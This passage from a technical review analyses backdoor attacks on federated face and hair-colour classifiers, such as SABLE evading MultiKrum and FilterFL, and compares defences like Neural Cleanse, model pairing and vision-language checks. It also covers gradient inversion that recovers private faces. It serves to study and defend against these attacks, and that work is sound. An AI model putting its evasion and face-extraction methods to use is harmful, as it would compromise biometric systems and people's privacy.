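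$L_{\text{reg}}$ is the average squared difference between the client's parameters and the shared model's. It is meant to make the update look ordinary to the server. According to Herath and colleagues, SABLE also restricts the attack to parameters that honest training changes little, as Neurotoxin does.

In the colour study, $\lambda_{\text{sep}}$ was 5 and $\lambda_{\text{reg}}$ was $10^{-6}$. If the formula is taken literally, this value of $\lambda_{\text{reg}}$ makes the closeness term too small to matter. If every parameter moved by 0.01, the average squared change would be 0.0001, and the term would add only $10^{-10}$ to the loss. The code may instead sum the squared changes, in which case the term would add about 0.001 for a network with 11 million parameters, roughly the size of the one used. If it averages them, the restriction on parameters or the low learning rate probably did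 more to keep the updates close to the shared model.

The first study varied both weights and found that the attack worked best at moderate values. However, it ran this test with Trimmed Mean, a rule against which SABLE does little better than a simpler attack. The test therefore does not show which term gets the backdoor past the rules that exclude whole updates.

### Results with five aggregation rules

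The simpler attack trains on a mixture of clean and triggered pictures, without the separation and closeness terms. Neither attack scales its updates, and all eight clients take part in every round. The tables give percentages, averaged over the last ten rounds and several runs, with standard deviations for attack success. The first column of figures shows the clean accuracy of a model trained by only the six honest clients.

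With ResNet-18, the smaller of the two networks:

| Rule | Honest clients only: clean accuracy | Simpler attack: clean accuracy | Simpler attack: success | SABLE: clean accuracy | SABLE: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 86.0 | 85.2 | 77.2 ± 4.8 | 84.5 | 81.3 ± 6.3 |
| Trimmed Mean | 85.5 | 87.5 | 80.0 ± 3.5 | 85.1 | 86.5 ± 6.0 |
| MultiKrum | 87.5 | 89.9 | 52.1 ± 0.8 | 79.5 | 84.5 ± 6.9 |
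| FLAME | 85.7 | 81.2 | 59.3 ± 10.4 | 83.7 | 59.8 ± 7.7 |
| FilterFL | 85.9 | 86.3 | 62.1 ± 4.8 | 82.6 | 87.8 ± 2.7 |

With VGG-16:

| Rule | Honest clients only: clean accuracy | Simpler attack: clean accuracy | Simpler attack: success | SABLE: clean accuracy | SABLE: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 84.3 | 87.0 | 91.6 ± 2.7 | 87.0 | 91.7 ± 1.9 |
| Trimmed Mean | 83.0 | 80.5 | 84.7 ± 2.5 | 80.5 | 83.6 ± 2.3 |
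| MultiKrum | 81.6 | 79.4 | 79.1 ± 9.2 | 80.9 | 94.5 ± 2.5 |
| FLAME | 81.2 | 81.3 | 70.3 ± 15.0 | 79.5 | 80.2 ± 4.2 |
| FilterFL | 84.5 | 91.3 | 57.6 ± 7.9 | 90.8 | 78.1 ± 10.4 |

SABLE improves little on the simpler attack under FedAvg and Trimmed Mean, where the simpler attack already works well. It improves most when the server tries to exclude poisoned updates. Against MultiKrum with ResNet-18, the simpler attack reaches 52.1% and SABLE reaches 84.5%. FilterFL is also much less effective against SABLE than against the simpler attack on both networks.

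FLAME is the only aggregation rule that keeps SABLE's success rate near 60%, and only with ResNet-18. With VGG-16, SABLE succeeds against FLAME 80.2% of the time. Even a 60% success rate would be a serious weakness if an attacker could submit several pictures.

The first study also tested VGG-16 on traffic signs, with a small blue hat above a stop sign as the trigger. FLAME had no useful effect, with success rates of 98.8% for the simpler attack and 99.4% for SABLE. With MultiKrum, the simpler attack succeeded 63.4% of the time, but SABLE succeeded 98.4% of the time. With FilterFL, both rates were about 90%, and clean accuracy fell to 78.9% even without dishonest clients, compared with at least 94% for the other rules. FLAME's partial success on hair colour is therefore weak evidence that it would stop semantic triggers on another task.

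### The cost in clean accuracy

SABLE succeeds against MultiKrum with ResNet-18, but the model then classifies only 79.5% of clean portraits correctly, compared with 87.5% when only the honest clients train. An operator who knew what accuracy to expect could notice this eight-point drop. With VGG-16, SABLE is more successful, and the difference in accuracy is only 0.7 points.

The drop may be larger because MultiKrum removed honest clients with unusual data, as it can when clients' data differ. If it excluded two honest clients and kept both dishonest ones, the dishonest share of the average would rise from 2/8 to 2/6. The model would also learn from fewer portraits of some hair colours.

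The comparison with six honest clients probably understates how much the attack reduces accuracy. Those clients have 6,000 portraits in total, but the attacked model also learns from the clean portraits on the two dishonest clients. With VGG-16 and FilterFL, accuracy is more than six points higher under attack than without the dishonest clients, which the researchers attribute to this extra clean data. A fairer comparison would be with a model trained by eight honest clients.

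Average accuracy can also hide a large loss for one group. *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate federated defences, recommends reporting accuracy separately for each client and, when classes are uneven, for each class. For a sunglasses trigger, the relevant group is honest wearers.

### Small groups and full participation

In the main SABLE experiment, a quarter of the clients were dishonest and contributed to every round. A further test with ten clients and ResNet-18 varied the dishonest share from 10% to 40%. Attack success rose with that share under FedAvg, Trimmed Mean and MultiKrum, reaching 100% under all three at 40%. At the lower shares, the attack was most successful under MultiKrum, so that defence appears to have helped the attacker.

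Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, argue that tests which guarantee the attacker's participation greatly exaggerate what an attacker can do in a large network. In their example, a server picks ten of 100 clients at random, and an attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 to be 99% sure of having at least four dishonest clients in a round. They recommend testing with random client selection and 1% to 10% dishonest clients.

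The SABLE attackers would have far less influence if two of 100 clients were dishonest and the server picked ten per round. About 81% of rounds would include neither attacker, which would give honest clients many rounds to overwrite the backdoor. The attackers' average weight over training would be 2%, compared with 25% in the experiment.

When Chen and colleagues tested six older backdoor attacks under more realistic conditions, several lost effectiveness or clearly reduced clean accuracy. SABLE was not among them. *Decoding FL Defenses* reports an even stronger effect of scale for a poisoning attack on a large text dataset. With a low share of dishonest clients, the attack had no effect even against plain averaging. Only 24% of the studies it reviewed used very many clients.

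The SABLE set-up is more realistic for a consortium of eight companies, though two of them would have to work together, or an attacker would have to break into both. Both dishonest clients are still active when the researchers measure success, so the results do not show how long the backdoor would last after those clients left.

The FedAvg results may be the most relevant to systems now in use, because Chen and colleagues found Krum or a similar defence in only three of the 14 federated learning platforms they reviewed. On a platform that only averages updates, an attacker would gain little from SABLE, since the simpler attack already succeeds 77% to 92% of the time.

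Training with SABLE also takes longer than honest training. On one graphics processor, a dishonest client needed 1.57 seconds per pass over its data with ResNet-18, compared with 0.58 for an honest client. In a network of phones, a server that drops slow clients might exclude the attacker, although an attacker with faster hardware could hide the delay.

### Black and white accessories

In the colour study, Herath and colleagues tested whether a trigger works better when its colour resembles the target hair colour. They used ResNet-18 and ten clients, two of them dishonest, and trained for 200 rounds. Each dishonest client had 300 edited portraits, the 300 originals and 400 other clean portraits. The edits added a mask or sunglasses, in either black or white. The dishonest clients tried to make the model classify black hair as "blond" in one set of runs and blond hair as "black" in the other.

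The table gives attack success in per cent with standard deviations. In the undefended runs, the dishonest clients used only the classification losses. In the defended runs, they used SABLE and the server used MultiKrum.

| Accessory and attack | Undefended: black accessory | Undefended: white accessory | Defended: black accessory | Defended: white accessory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, black hair to "blond" | 84.7 ± 11.1 | 91.7 ± 2.1 | 71.8 ± 35.5 | 86.1 ± 11.1 |
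| Mask, blond hair to "black" | 99.9 ± 0.3 | 91.3 ± 4.2 | 99.8 ± 0.4 | 95.5 ± 0.8 |
| Sunglasses, black hair to "blond" | 87.9 ± 4.4 | 94.1 ± 2.3 | 90.1 ± 2.6 | 96.9 ± 2.2 |
| Sunglasses, blond hair to "black" | 96.6 ± 1.4 | 93.0 ± 1.1 | 97.7 ± 1.2 | 94.9 ± 1.2 |

In all eight comparisons, white accessories work better when the target hair colour is blond, and black accessories work better when it is black. If accessory colour made no difference, the chance of eight independent comparisons all matching the prediction would be 1 in 256. These comparisons are not fully independent, because the same combinations of accessory and hair colour appear in both sets of runs. With only four independent comparisons, the chance would be 1 in 16.

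The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Herath and colleagues put the gain from a matching colour at about 3% to 7%, but the gaps in their results range from 2.8 to 14.3 percentage points. The largest gap depends on the black mask's average in the defended runs, which was 71.8% with a standard deviation of 35.5 points.

A spread that large suggests that the attack nearly always worked in some measurements and hardly ever in others. For example, eight results of 89.5% and two of 1% would average 71.8%, with a standard deviation of 35.4 points. The black mask would then usually beat the white mask's average of 86.1%, and the 14-point gap would reflect occasional failures rather than a consistent effect of colour. Clean accuracy was also unstable in the same runs, at 78.7% with a standard deviation of 12.6 points, so the model itself may sometimes have failed to train properly.

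The defended runs differ from the undefended runs in both the attack and the server's aggregation rule, so they cannot show how much MultiKrum helps. The black-sunglasses trigger targeting blond hair succeeds slightly more often with the defence than without it. SABLE may have made the attack stronger while MultiKrum made it weaker. Separating the two effects would require running SABLE without a defence and the simpler attack with MultiKrum.

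Results differ more between the two studies than between most of the colours. In the first study, the simpler attack with sunglasses made the model label hair "black" in 77.2% of cases with ResNet-18 and plain averaging. The most comparable results without a defence in the colour study are 96.6% for black sunglasses and 93.0% for white ones. The studies used different numbers of clients, among other differences, so a gap of a few points between colours may not carry over to another federation.

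Defenders should test against more than one colour of an accessory, because a rule that looks adequate against black masks could do worse against white ones.

### How an honest model would label the same pictures

Neither study reports how often a model trained without attackers gives the target answer for people in sunglasses or masks. The first reports such a model's accuracy on ordinary portraits, but not its answers on the edited ones. The colour study has no such model for comparison. Some of the reported attack success may therefore come from ordinary mistakes.

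CelebA gives a reason to expect such mistakes. In *Breaking the Spurious Causality of Conditional Generation*, Nam, Mo and colleagues (2022) point out that few blond people in the dataset wear eyeglasses. They trained a blond-hair classifier and tested it on computer-generated faces, where blond faces with glasses tended to have a higher classification loss than those without. A hair-colour model may thus treat glasses as evidence against blond hair, which would help an attacker who wants the model to answer "black". The test used eyeglasses and generated faces, so it does not give a baseline for sunglasses on real portraits.

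An average over several targets doesn't show the rate for any one of them. Wenger and colleagues report a target rate of 10% for models without a backdoor, averaged over the ten people their model could name. Each picture receives exactly one of the ten names, so the average has to be 10% whatever mistakes the model makes. For a model that chooses among four hair colours, the average would be 25%, but the rate for "black" alone could be much higher or lower.

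Ordinary mistakes are unlikely to explain success rates above 90%, since a model without the backdoor classifies about 86% of clean portraits correctly. These mistakes matter more for results near 60%. If a model without the backdoor already labelled 30% of the triggered portraits "black", FLAME would have removed more of the backdoor's effect than the reported rate implies.

A colour bias in the honest model could explain some or all of the colour effect without any backdoor. A white mask brightens the picture, which might make the honest model more likely to predict "blond". In the undefended runs, the white mask beats the black one by seven points on this target. If the honest model's errors fell exactly on the pictures where the backdoor failed, it could explain the whole gap by mislabelling 7% of the white-mask pictures and none of the black-mask ones. If its errors were unrelated to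 the backdoor's failures, it would have to mislabel about 46% of the white-mask pictures, still with no black-mask errors. Running the honest model on the same edited portraits would show how much of the effect comes from this bias.

### Edited accessories and worn ones

In both studies, the image-editing tool MGIE added the accessories to the training and test pictures, so nobody wore a real mask or sunglasses for the test. In the colour study, Herath and colleagues discarded edits with obvious flaws. The face recognition model could partly have learned to recognise traces of the editing tool, such as unusual smoothness around the eyes. These traces would appear in every triggered test picture but not in a photograph of someone wearing real sunglasses.

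Evidence from central training on face identification is mixed on whether backdoors trained on edited pictures also respond to real accessories. Wenger and colleagues found that theirs did, but they had made the edits by photographing the real object against a blank background and placing its image on the faces, so the training pictures showed the same object that people later wore. MGIE generates a new accessory for each portrait, which may look less like a particular real one.

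In a separate test, a backdoor trained on photographs of people wearing a bandana still worked 95% of the time on faces taken from phone videos in a new setting. This suggests that a worn trigger can still work when the camera and surroundings change, once the model has learned from real examples.

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) tested glasses as a trigger on a model that recognised 1,283 people. The attacker blended faint glasses into the poisoned pictures, but real glasses worked reliably as triggers only when the attacker also added photographs of people wearing them. Five volunteers took part, and each test used photographs of one volunteer whose pictures were not in the poisoned data.

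With sunglasses, 20 real photographs and 20 edited ones were enough for a 100% success rate on two volunteers. The rates for the other three stayed below 100% even with 180 edited photographs. Reading glasses worked less well. Each rate is based on only five photographs, and an attack counted only if the model was more than 85% confident. The edited glasses were faint, which may also explain why they were a poor substitute for real ones.

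SABLE uses clearly visible sunglasses, so it may carry over to worn accessories better than the 2017 attack did. The Purdue researchers list wearable accessories as future work. A test would run both an attacked and a clean model on photographs of people with different hair colours, each photographed with and without the real accessory.

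## Checks on the data, the finished model and the input image

A defender who cannot find the backdoor by comparing clients' updates can look for it in the training images, the finished model or the input image. Most of these checks do not need individual updates, so they work with secure aggregation. But researchers developed nearly all of them for central training, where one party holds both the images and the model. In a federation, the party that wants to run a check often lacks something it needs. All the experiments below used central training.

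### Sealing face images before training

Muhammed, Medvedev and Gonçalves (2026), in *From Noise to Meaning*, describe a way to store face images so that nobody can alter them unnoticed before training. The method uses secret sharing, which splits an image into pieces that reveal nothing on their own.

1. A trusted third party cuts six patches out of a frontal face image (eyes, eyebrows, nose and mouth) and deletes the original.
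2. It generates a block of random bits $A$ for the person and combines it with each patch $P_i$ to give $E_i=P_i\oplus A$. The operation $\oplus$ outputs 1 wherever two bits differ.
3. It hides each $E_i$ in the least significant bits of an ordinary picture, such as a landscape or a chest X-ray, and adds a cryptographic hash and a watermark.
4. It keeps $A$ and sends the disguised pieces to different institutions for storage.
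5. Before training, the system checks every piece, leaves out any patch that fails, and recovers the others as $E_i\oplus A=P_i$.

If a patch contains the bits 1011 and the random bits are 0110, the stored piece is 1101. Combining that piece with 0110 again restores 1011. Deleting $A$ makes all of a person's pieces useless, so people can withdraw their data.

The hash is a short fingerprint of the hidden data that changes if even one bit changes. The watermark reveals coarser damage. Together they detected all substituted pieces and 99.97% of those with 1% of their bits flipped. Detection rates were lower for cropping (98.3%), compression (95.2%), deliberately optimised changes (94.5%) and blurring (91.8%). False alarms occurred in at most 0.15% of cases. The paper's summary figure of over 99.9% is too high for cropping and compression.

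The secrecy is also incomplete, because all six patches of a face share the same random bits. If two institutions combine their pieces, the random bits cancel out and leave $E_1\oplus E_2=P_1\oplus P_2$, a mixture of two facial features rather than noise.

These checks verify only that a piece has not changed since the third party made it. If Ben wears the trigger sunglasses in his original photographs, or submits strangers' photographs as his own, the third party seals the poisoned pictures and they pass every later check. A dishonest client can also add the trigger after recovering the patches, or edit its update. Muhammed and colleagues did not test the system against a backdoor. They argue that an attacker without verified pieces cannot train a coherent local model, but a dishonest client has verified pieces of its own.

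The method could still stop an intruder from altering an honest client's stored pictures. Using it across a whole federation would require a third party that sees every face, which federated learning is meant to avoid. A company could act as the trusted party for its own archive.

### Limits on what the model learns

Le Roux and colleagues recommend training face models on many people and capping the number of pictures per person. If an attacker controls one person's pictures and the cap is 100, the attacker can poison at most 0.01% of a training set of a million pictures. The researchers' corner-patch backdoor failed at that rate but still worked at 0.05%, which is the maximum rate for a set of 200,000 pictures.

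This protection does not carry over to federated learning, because a dishonest client trains on its own pictures and can poison any number of them. The closest equivalent would be a limit on each client's weight in the average.

Early Identity Pruning is a defence based on the observation that a network trained from scratch learns poisoned identities faster than ordinary ones. After every 500 training batches, it removes the person the network currently recognises best from the training data, stopping once it has removed ten people. (The printed algorithm selects the person with the lowest accuracy, but the description makes clear that it should be the highest.) On five network designs, attack success fell to zero by about batch 3,000, and the finished models were about as accurate as normally trained ones. The defence also removed nine honest people's pictures, out of thousands.

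Pruning requires labelled pictures and a record of how well the model recognises each person. In a federation, each client has these only for its own people, and a dishonest client would not remove its own poisoned identity.

### Reconstructing a trigger with Neural Cleanse

After training, a defender can search the model for a trigger without having seen one. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) is based on the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the target identity. Getting a model to identify any face as "Anna" normally requires large changes to the picture, but a small patch may be enough if the model has a backdoor.

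For each possible target $t$, the method looks for the smallest pattern that makes the model $f$ output $t$ for a set of clean pictures $x$:

$$\min_{m,p}\ \sum_x L\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p),\,t\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1 .$$

The mask $m$ determines which pixels change and how strongly, $p$ gives their new colours, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term is small when the pattern works, and the second is small when the pattern covers little of the image.

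The defender then checks whether one target needs an unusually small pattern. As *BELT* (2023) explains, the anomaly index compares the smallest size $s_{\min}$ with the median size:

$$\text{index}=\frac{|s_{\min}-\operatorname{median}(s)|}{1.4826\cdot\text{MAD}} .$$

MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their median, and the constant makes it comparable to a standard deviation. An index above 2 counts as evidence of a backdoor.

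Suppose the smallest patterns for seven people cover 30, 80, 95, 100, 105, 110 and 120 pixels. The median is 100 and the MAD is 10, so the person with the 30-pixel pattern has an index of $70/14.826=4.7$ and is the suspected target. If that person's trigger were a pair of sunglasses and the smallest working pattern covered 85 pixels, the largest index among the seven people would be only 1.3 and the defender would miss the backdoor.

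The number of classes also affects the test. If the pattern sizes of clean classes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them would fall more than two standard deviations below the median. The chance of a false alarm would then be 21% with ten people, and about 29 people would be wrongly flagged in a model with 1,283. But Wang, Yao and colleagues report that the method was highly effective in tests that included a face model with many labels, so real sizes may not follow a normal distribution. With only two classes, such as "blond" and "not blond", the index is always 0.67, so the test can never raise an alarm.

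*Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that the search can get stuck and miss even the simple patches it was designed to find. It can also find almost perfect "triggers" for classes that nobody poisoned. On CIFAR-10, one reconstructed trigger looked like an aeroplane. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) points out that such methods assume a fixed pattern of pixels, so they miss triggers such as a change in image style. Make-up and photo filters may escape detection for the same reason.

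Neural Cleanse is still a standard test for new attacks. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), for example, runs it for up to 300 optimisation steps per class, which would come to as many as about 385,000 steps for 1,283 people. Finding a trigger that works only for one chosen person would require a search over 1.6 million pairs of people.

To search for a trigger, the defender needs the model's parameters, a list of classes and some correctly labelled faces. A server could use public faces, but it has a list of classes only if clients share their final layer. In designs where they don't, such as Bai and colleagues' FedFace, each client can test only its own people as targets. If the search found a trigger, honest clients could add it to their own pictures, keep the correct labels and train on those pictures. Neural Cleanse proposes this as one of its repairs for centrally trained models.

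### Finding poisoned pictures with Activation Clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) uses the trained model to find poisoned pictures in its training set. A backdoored model labels Anna's real pictures "Anna" because of her features, but labels strangers "Anna" because of their sunglasses. This difference should be visible in the network's activations.

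1. The defender runs every training picture labelled "Anna" through the network and records the values in its last hidden layer.
2. An algorithm reduces these values to a few numbers per picture and splits the pictures into two groups.
3. The defender compares the groups. A small group clearly separate from the rest suggests poisoning, while two similar-sized groups close together suggest clean data.
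4. The defender repeats this for every other label.

If 20 of the 100 pictures labelled "Anna" show strangers in sunglasses, the algorithm should ideally put those 20 in one group and the other 80 in another. However, it always produces two groups, even from clean data, and clean face pictures can also divide unevenly. For example, if Anna wears glasses in a fifth of her own photographs, the split could look much the same.

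The larger problem in federated learning is that the check needs the poisoned pictures, and only the dishonest client has them. The server could ask every client to run the check, but it would have to trust the results. An honest client could use the check to find pictures that someone else had secretly added to its data. Activation Clustering and Neural Cleanse have both failed against a source-specific backdoor, which the next section describes.

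### Searching for sunglasses and hats

Neural Cleanse produces a pattern of pixels that may not resemble anything a person could wear. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* adds a search for a matching real object. The defender collects pictures of accessories from the internet and reconstructs a rough trigger, using an extra loss term that favours smooth areas over scattered pixels. An algorithm places each accessory where it best matches the reconstructed trigger. The defender then adds each accessory to clean faces and counts how often the model outputs the target.

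The model in the experiments recognised 1,283 people from YouTube Faces, and the defender used 200 clean pictures to reconstruct the pattern. The attackers' accessories were similar but not identical to those in the defender's collection. In the brute-force comparison, the defender tried every accessory at several positions and sizes without reconstructing a pattern first. The table gives percentages of networks. A trigger is "working" if it fools the network on more than 80% of pictures.

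| Attack and candidate objects | Networks | Right trigger in top five: guided search | Right trigger in top five: brute force | Working trigger found: guided search | Working trigger found: brute force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One accessory, 50 candidates | 50 | 74 | 56 | 92 | 82 |
| One accessory, 151 candidates | 50 | 68 | 38 | 96 | 84 |
| Two accessories worn together | 10 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 10 |

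With 50 candidates, the guided search identified the right accessory in 37 networks, and brute force did so in 28. The guided search's advantage grew when the collection included 101 unrelated objects. For pairs of accessories, it found the right combination in only two of ten networks but a working one in eight. A working trigger is enough to reject a model, but a guard who needs to know what to look for would want the right one.

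These results assume that the defender already knows the target. To decide whether a model has a backdoor, the defender must repeat the search for every person on the list. In a test with ten clean and ten backdoored networks, this full search flagged 94% of the backdoored networks but also half of the clean ones. If one in ten models had a backdoor, only about 17% of the flagged models would have one.

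The paper attributes these false alarms to unintended backdoors in the clean networks. If a hat or mask makes a clean model output one person's name, the model has a weakness, but this is not evidence that a client cheated. A server that excluded clients on this basis could remove honest ones.

This check suits a federation with a shared list of people better than Activation Clustering does, because the server doesn't need any client's pictures. Public faces would probably be enough if the trigger works on everyone. But the method can find only objects similar to those in the defender's collection, which might not include a beige sticky note and could not include a smile.

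### Comparing two models

A verification model has no fixed list of targets to search. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection on Open-Set Classification* (Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2024) instead compares two face models each time somebody uses the system. None of the ten earlier detection methods it lists had been evaluated on open-set recognition.

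Two models place the same face at different points, so their embeddings are not directly comparable. The defender therefore learns a linear translation from one model's embedding $e_1$ to the other's, $e_2$. The agreement score is

$$s=\cos(We_1+c,\;e_2),$$

where training chooses the matrix $W$ and the vector $c$ to make $s$ large on clean faces. This took about 13,000 pictures without names and a few seconds on an ordinary graphics card.

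If Ben puts on the trigger sunglasses, the backdoored model outputs an embedding close to Anna's, while the other model still outputs one close to Ben's. The score then falls below a threshold, and the system rejects the picture without having to identify which model is backdoored.

The tests used a backdoor that let one chosen person pass as another. The trigger was either a large checkerboard on the cheek or a small square in the middle of the face. The backdoored model was a FaceNet trained on CASIA-WebFace. The table shows the percentage of triggered pictures that the check missed when the defender set the threshold to flag 0.1%, 1% or 5% of clean pictures.

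| Trigger | Second model | 0.1% of clean pictures flagged | 1% flagged | 5% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | clean FaceNet | 14.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Large | InsightFace, a different design | 75.6 | 36.6 | 1.9 |
| Large | another backdoored FaceNet | 76.5 | 31.2 | 2.0 |
| Small | clean FaceNet | 47.4 | 11.1 | 4.2 |
| Small | InsightFace, a different design | 80.0 | 33.2 | 4.9 |
| Small | another backdoored FaceNet | 42.9 | 12.2 | 3.6 |

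The check works well only at the setting that flags 5% of clean pictures. In an office with 500 entries a day, that would mean 25 false alarms a day. The 1% setting would reduce this to five, but the pairs that include InsightFace would miss about a third of the attacks. Unusual accessories cause more false alarms. At the 5% setting, pairs of models without backdoors flagged between 13% and 31% of the pictures with a trigger.

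Le Roux and colleagues suggest that model pairing would also work against a backdoor that anyone can use, but they did not test this. They write that at least one model must be known to be clean. The results with two backdoored networks suggest that it is enough for the two models not to share the same backdoor.

Unnervik and colleagues expect the check to work best against the most successful backdoors, because a perfect backdoor makes the model output exactly the victim's embedding. An attacker who knows about the check could instead train a backdoor that only just reaches the matching threshold. Suppose Anna's and Ben's embeddings are at right angles and the threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.45. A triggered embedding can then have a similarity of 0.45 to Anna's and $\sqrt{1-0.45^2}=0.89$ to Ben's. The system would accept Ben as Anna, but the two models would disagree only slightly.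 No published experiment seems to have tested this.

Anyone with both models and some unlabelled faces can use model pairing, including a company that operates a face-recognition door. In a federation, finding a suitable second model is difficult, because a dishonest client can plant the same backdoor in both models if the same clients train them. An outside supplier could provide the second model, even if it is less accurate on the federation's own users. Alternatively, the server could divide the clients into two groups and train one model with each, so that a single attacker reaches only one model, but each model would then learn from fewer people.

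*Performing And Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms* (Unnervik, 2024) also describes a check that compares a finished model's parameters with those of known clean models. A federation would struggle to produce clean models for this comparison, because the attacker may be among the clients training them.

### Checking the picture with vision-language models

A defender can also check the input picture for anything suspicious without using the face model. *From Detection to Correction* (Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) does this with TrueBiometric, which uses five vision-language models, which can describe pictures in words: Grok-3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini-high and GPT-4.1. Each model received the picture and the same request to look for stickers, unnatural make-up, digitally inserted accessories, noise and similar signs of editing. If at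 least three models detected any of these signs, the system treated the picture as poisoned.

The face tests used 100 pictures from PubFig and 100 from LFW. The vote flagged all 27 poisoned pictures, 10 from PubFig and 17 from LFW. It also flagged five of the 90 clean PubFig pictures (5.56%) and one of the 83 clean LFW pictures (1.20%). Because so few pictures were poisoned, the detection rates are very uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals that extend down to 69% on PubFig and 80% on LFW.

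Voting did not clearly help. GPT-4.1 alone made no mistakes on either set, while Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 48% of the clean PubFig pictures and missed three of the ten poisoned ones. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

The triggers were also easier to find than some attackers' would be. The poisoned pictures contained the kinds of trigger listed in the instructions, which were lipstick, blush, eye shadow and patches. The make-up was a preset pattern blended into the face, which is simpler than the trigger in the original MakeupAttack. A photograph of somebody in real sunglasses contains no sign of editing for the vision-language models to detect. If they flagged all sunglasses, they would also reject honest wearers.

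TrueBiometric then tries to neutralise the trigger in flagged pictures by adding noise. It repeatedly changes the picture $x$ in the direction that makes a classifier $f$ more likely to output the true name $y$:

$$x\leftarrow x-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and a limit on the total change keeps each pixel within a set range of its original value. The repair restored the correct name for every poisoned picture, but this is weak evidence that the method would work in practice, because the algorithm needs the person's true name, which the system is supposed to find. It also needs a classifier trained only on clean pictures, although the paper presents the method as usable without trusted training data. A defender with such a classifier could use it for recognition directly.

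The noise could also change colour values by up to about 139 of 255 levels on PubFig and 169 on LFW, compared with 16 in the clean-label attacks by Dao and colleagues. With changes that large, the same procedure could probably make the classifier output almost any name. If a verification system used the claimed name in place of the true one, the repair could turn a rejected picture of Ben into one accepted as Anna.

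The detection step is more useful than the repair because it needs only the picture, so whoever runs the camera could apply it to a federated model without involving the server. But sending every face to five commercial services would undo much of the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide. Running a vision-language model on the company's own computers would avoid this, but Wahida and colleagues did not test one.

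### What a federation would need

| Check | What it needs | Who in a federation has it | Published test on a federated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-detecting secret sharing | a trusted party that sees the original faces | a company, for its own archive | none known |
| Cap on pictures per person | a count of each person's pictures | each client, for its own people | none known |
| Early Identity Pruning | labelled training pictures and accuracy for each person | each client, for its own people | none known |
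| Neural Cleanse | model parameters, a list of classes, clean labelled faces | the server, if clients share the final layer and it has public faces | against a source-specific backdoor (next section) |
| Activation Clustering | the poisoned training pictures and the model's internal values | the client whose data are poisoned | against a source-specific backdoor (next section) |
| Wearable-trigger search | the same as Neural Cleanse, plus pictures of accessories | the server, under the same conditions | none known |
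| Comparison with clean models' parameters | several models known to be clean | probably nobody | none known |
| Model pairing | a second model without the same backdoor, unlabelled faces | any user of the shared model who can obtain a second one | none known |
| Vision-language vote | the input picture and access to the vision-language models | whoever runs the camera | none known |
| Noise repair | the person's true name and a classifier trained on clean data | probably nobody at the time of use | none known |

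## Inferring private faces and attributes, and using them for a backdoor

Federated learning keeps face images on the clients, but each client computes its update from those images, so the update carries information about them. Anyone who receives the updates, or successive versions of the shared model, can try to extract that information. A curious server operator might want to know whose faces a client holds. An attacker who controls a client might want other people's faces for training, because a backdoor that works only for a particular person is easier to build with pictures of that person, which may be on another client.

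### How an update can contain a picture

*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of server that try to infer private data. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol and only analyses what it receives. A malicious server changes the model to make it leak more information.

In some networks, even the honest-but-curious server can recover pictures exactly. Suppose that each neuron in the first layer multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds a bias, and stays inactive if the result is negative. If only one picture $x$ activates a neuron, the gradients of the loss $L$ for that neuron's weights $w$ and bias $b$ are

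$$\nabla_w L=c\,x,\qquad \nabla_b L=c,$$

where $c$ measures how strongly the neuron affects the loss. Dividing the first by the second gives the picture. For two pixels with brightness 0.2 and 0.7 and $c=0.5$, the client would send 0.10 and 0.35 for the weights and 0.5 for the bias, and the server would get back 0.2 and 0.7.

When a batch contains many pictures, most neurons respond to several of them, so each of those neurons' gradients is a sum of contributions from different pictures. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) first recover the pictures that are isolated, meaning that some neuron responds to no other picture. They then subtract those pictures' contributions, which isolates more pictures, and repeat the process. Without altering the model, they recovered 94% to 100% of the pictures in batches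 of up to 128 everyday photographs.

The method requires a fully connected first layer and an update that contains the gradient of a single batch. Face networks usually begin with convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the picture, so the simple division does not work on them. Under FedAvg, a client takes several training steps before sending its update, so the update is not the gradient of a single batch. Where both conditions hold, secure aggregation may not help much in a small group. Ten clients with 12 pictures each produce the same total gradient as one client with all 120, which is within the range that the attack handled. The server would not know which client held which picture.

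For other networks, the server can search for a picture whose gradient resembles the one it received. Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) did this with CelebA portraits in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*. Their clients trained only a small set of added parameters, which normally makes such searches harder. The server therefore prescribed a network with extra trainable parameters for the position of each part of the picture. With these parameters, the typical squared pixel error was about a sixth of that from the same attack without them.

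Badiya and colleagues' main tests used one picture per update and assumed that the server knew its label. *GUIDE* (2025) calls single-picture updates unrealistic in its criticism of an earlier attack, but Badiya and colleagues report that their gains persist with larger batches and several local steps. An update from a phone that holds only its owner's selfies may also leak more than one from a mixed batch, because even a blurred average of the selfies shows one person.

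### Early results: generated faces

*Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017) showed that another client can extract faces too. The attack uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network, the generator, produces pictures and a second, the discriminator, judges them. The attacker uses the shared model as the discriminator. If the model has an output for Anna, the attacker can train a generator until the model labels the generated pictures "Anna".

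The attacker also trained the model on the generated pictures with a false label. This forced Anna's client to teach the model finer differences between her real face and the imitation, and those differences helped the generator improve.

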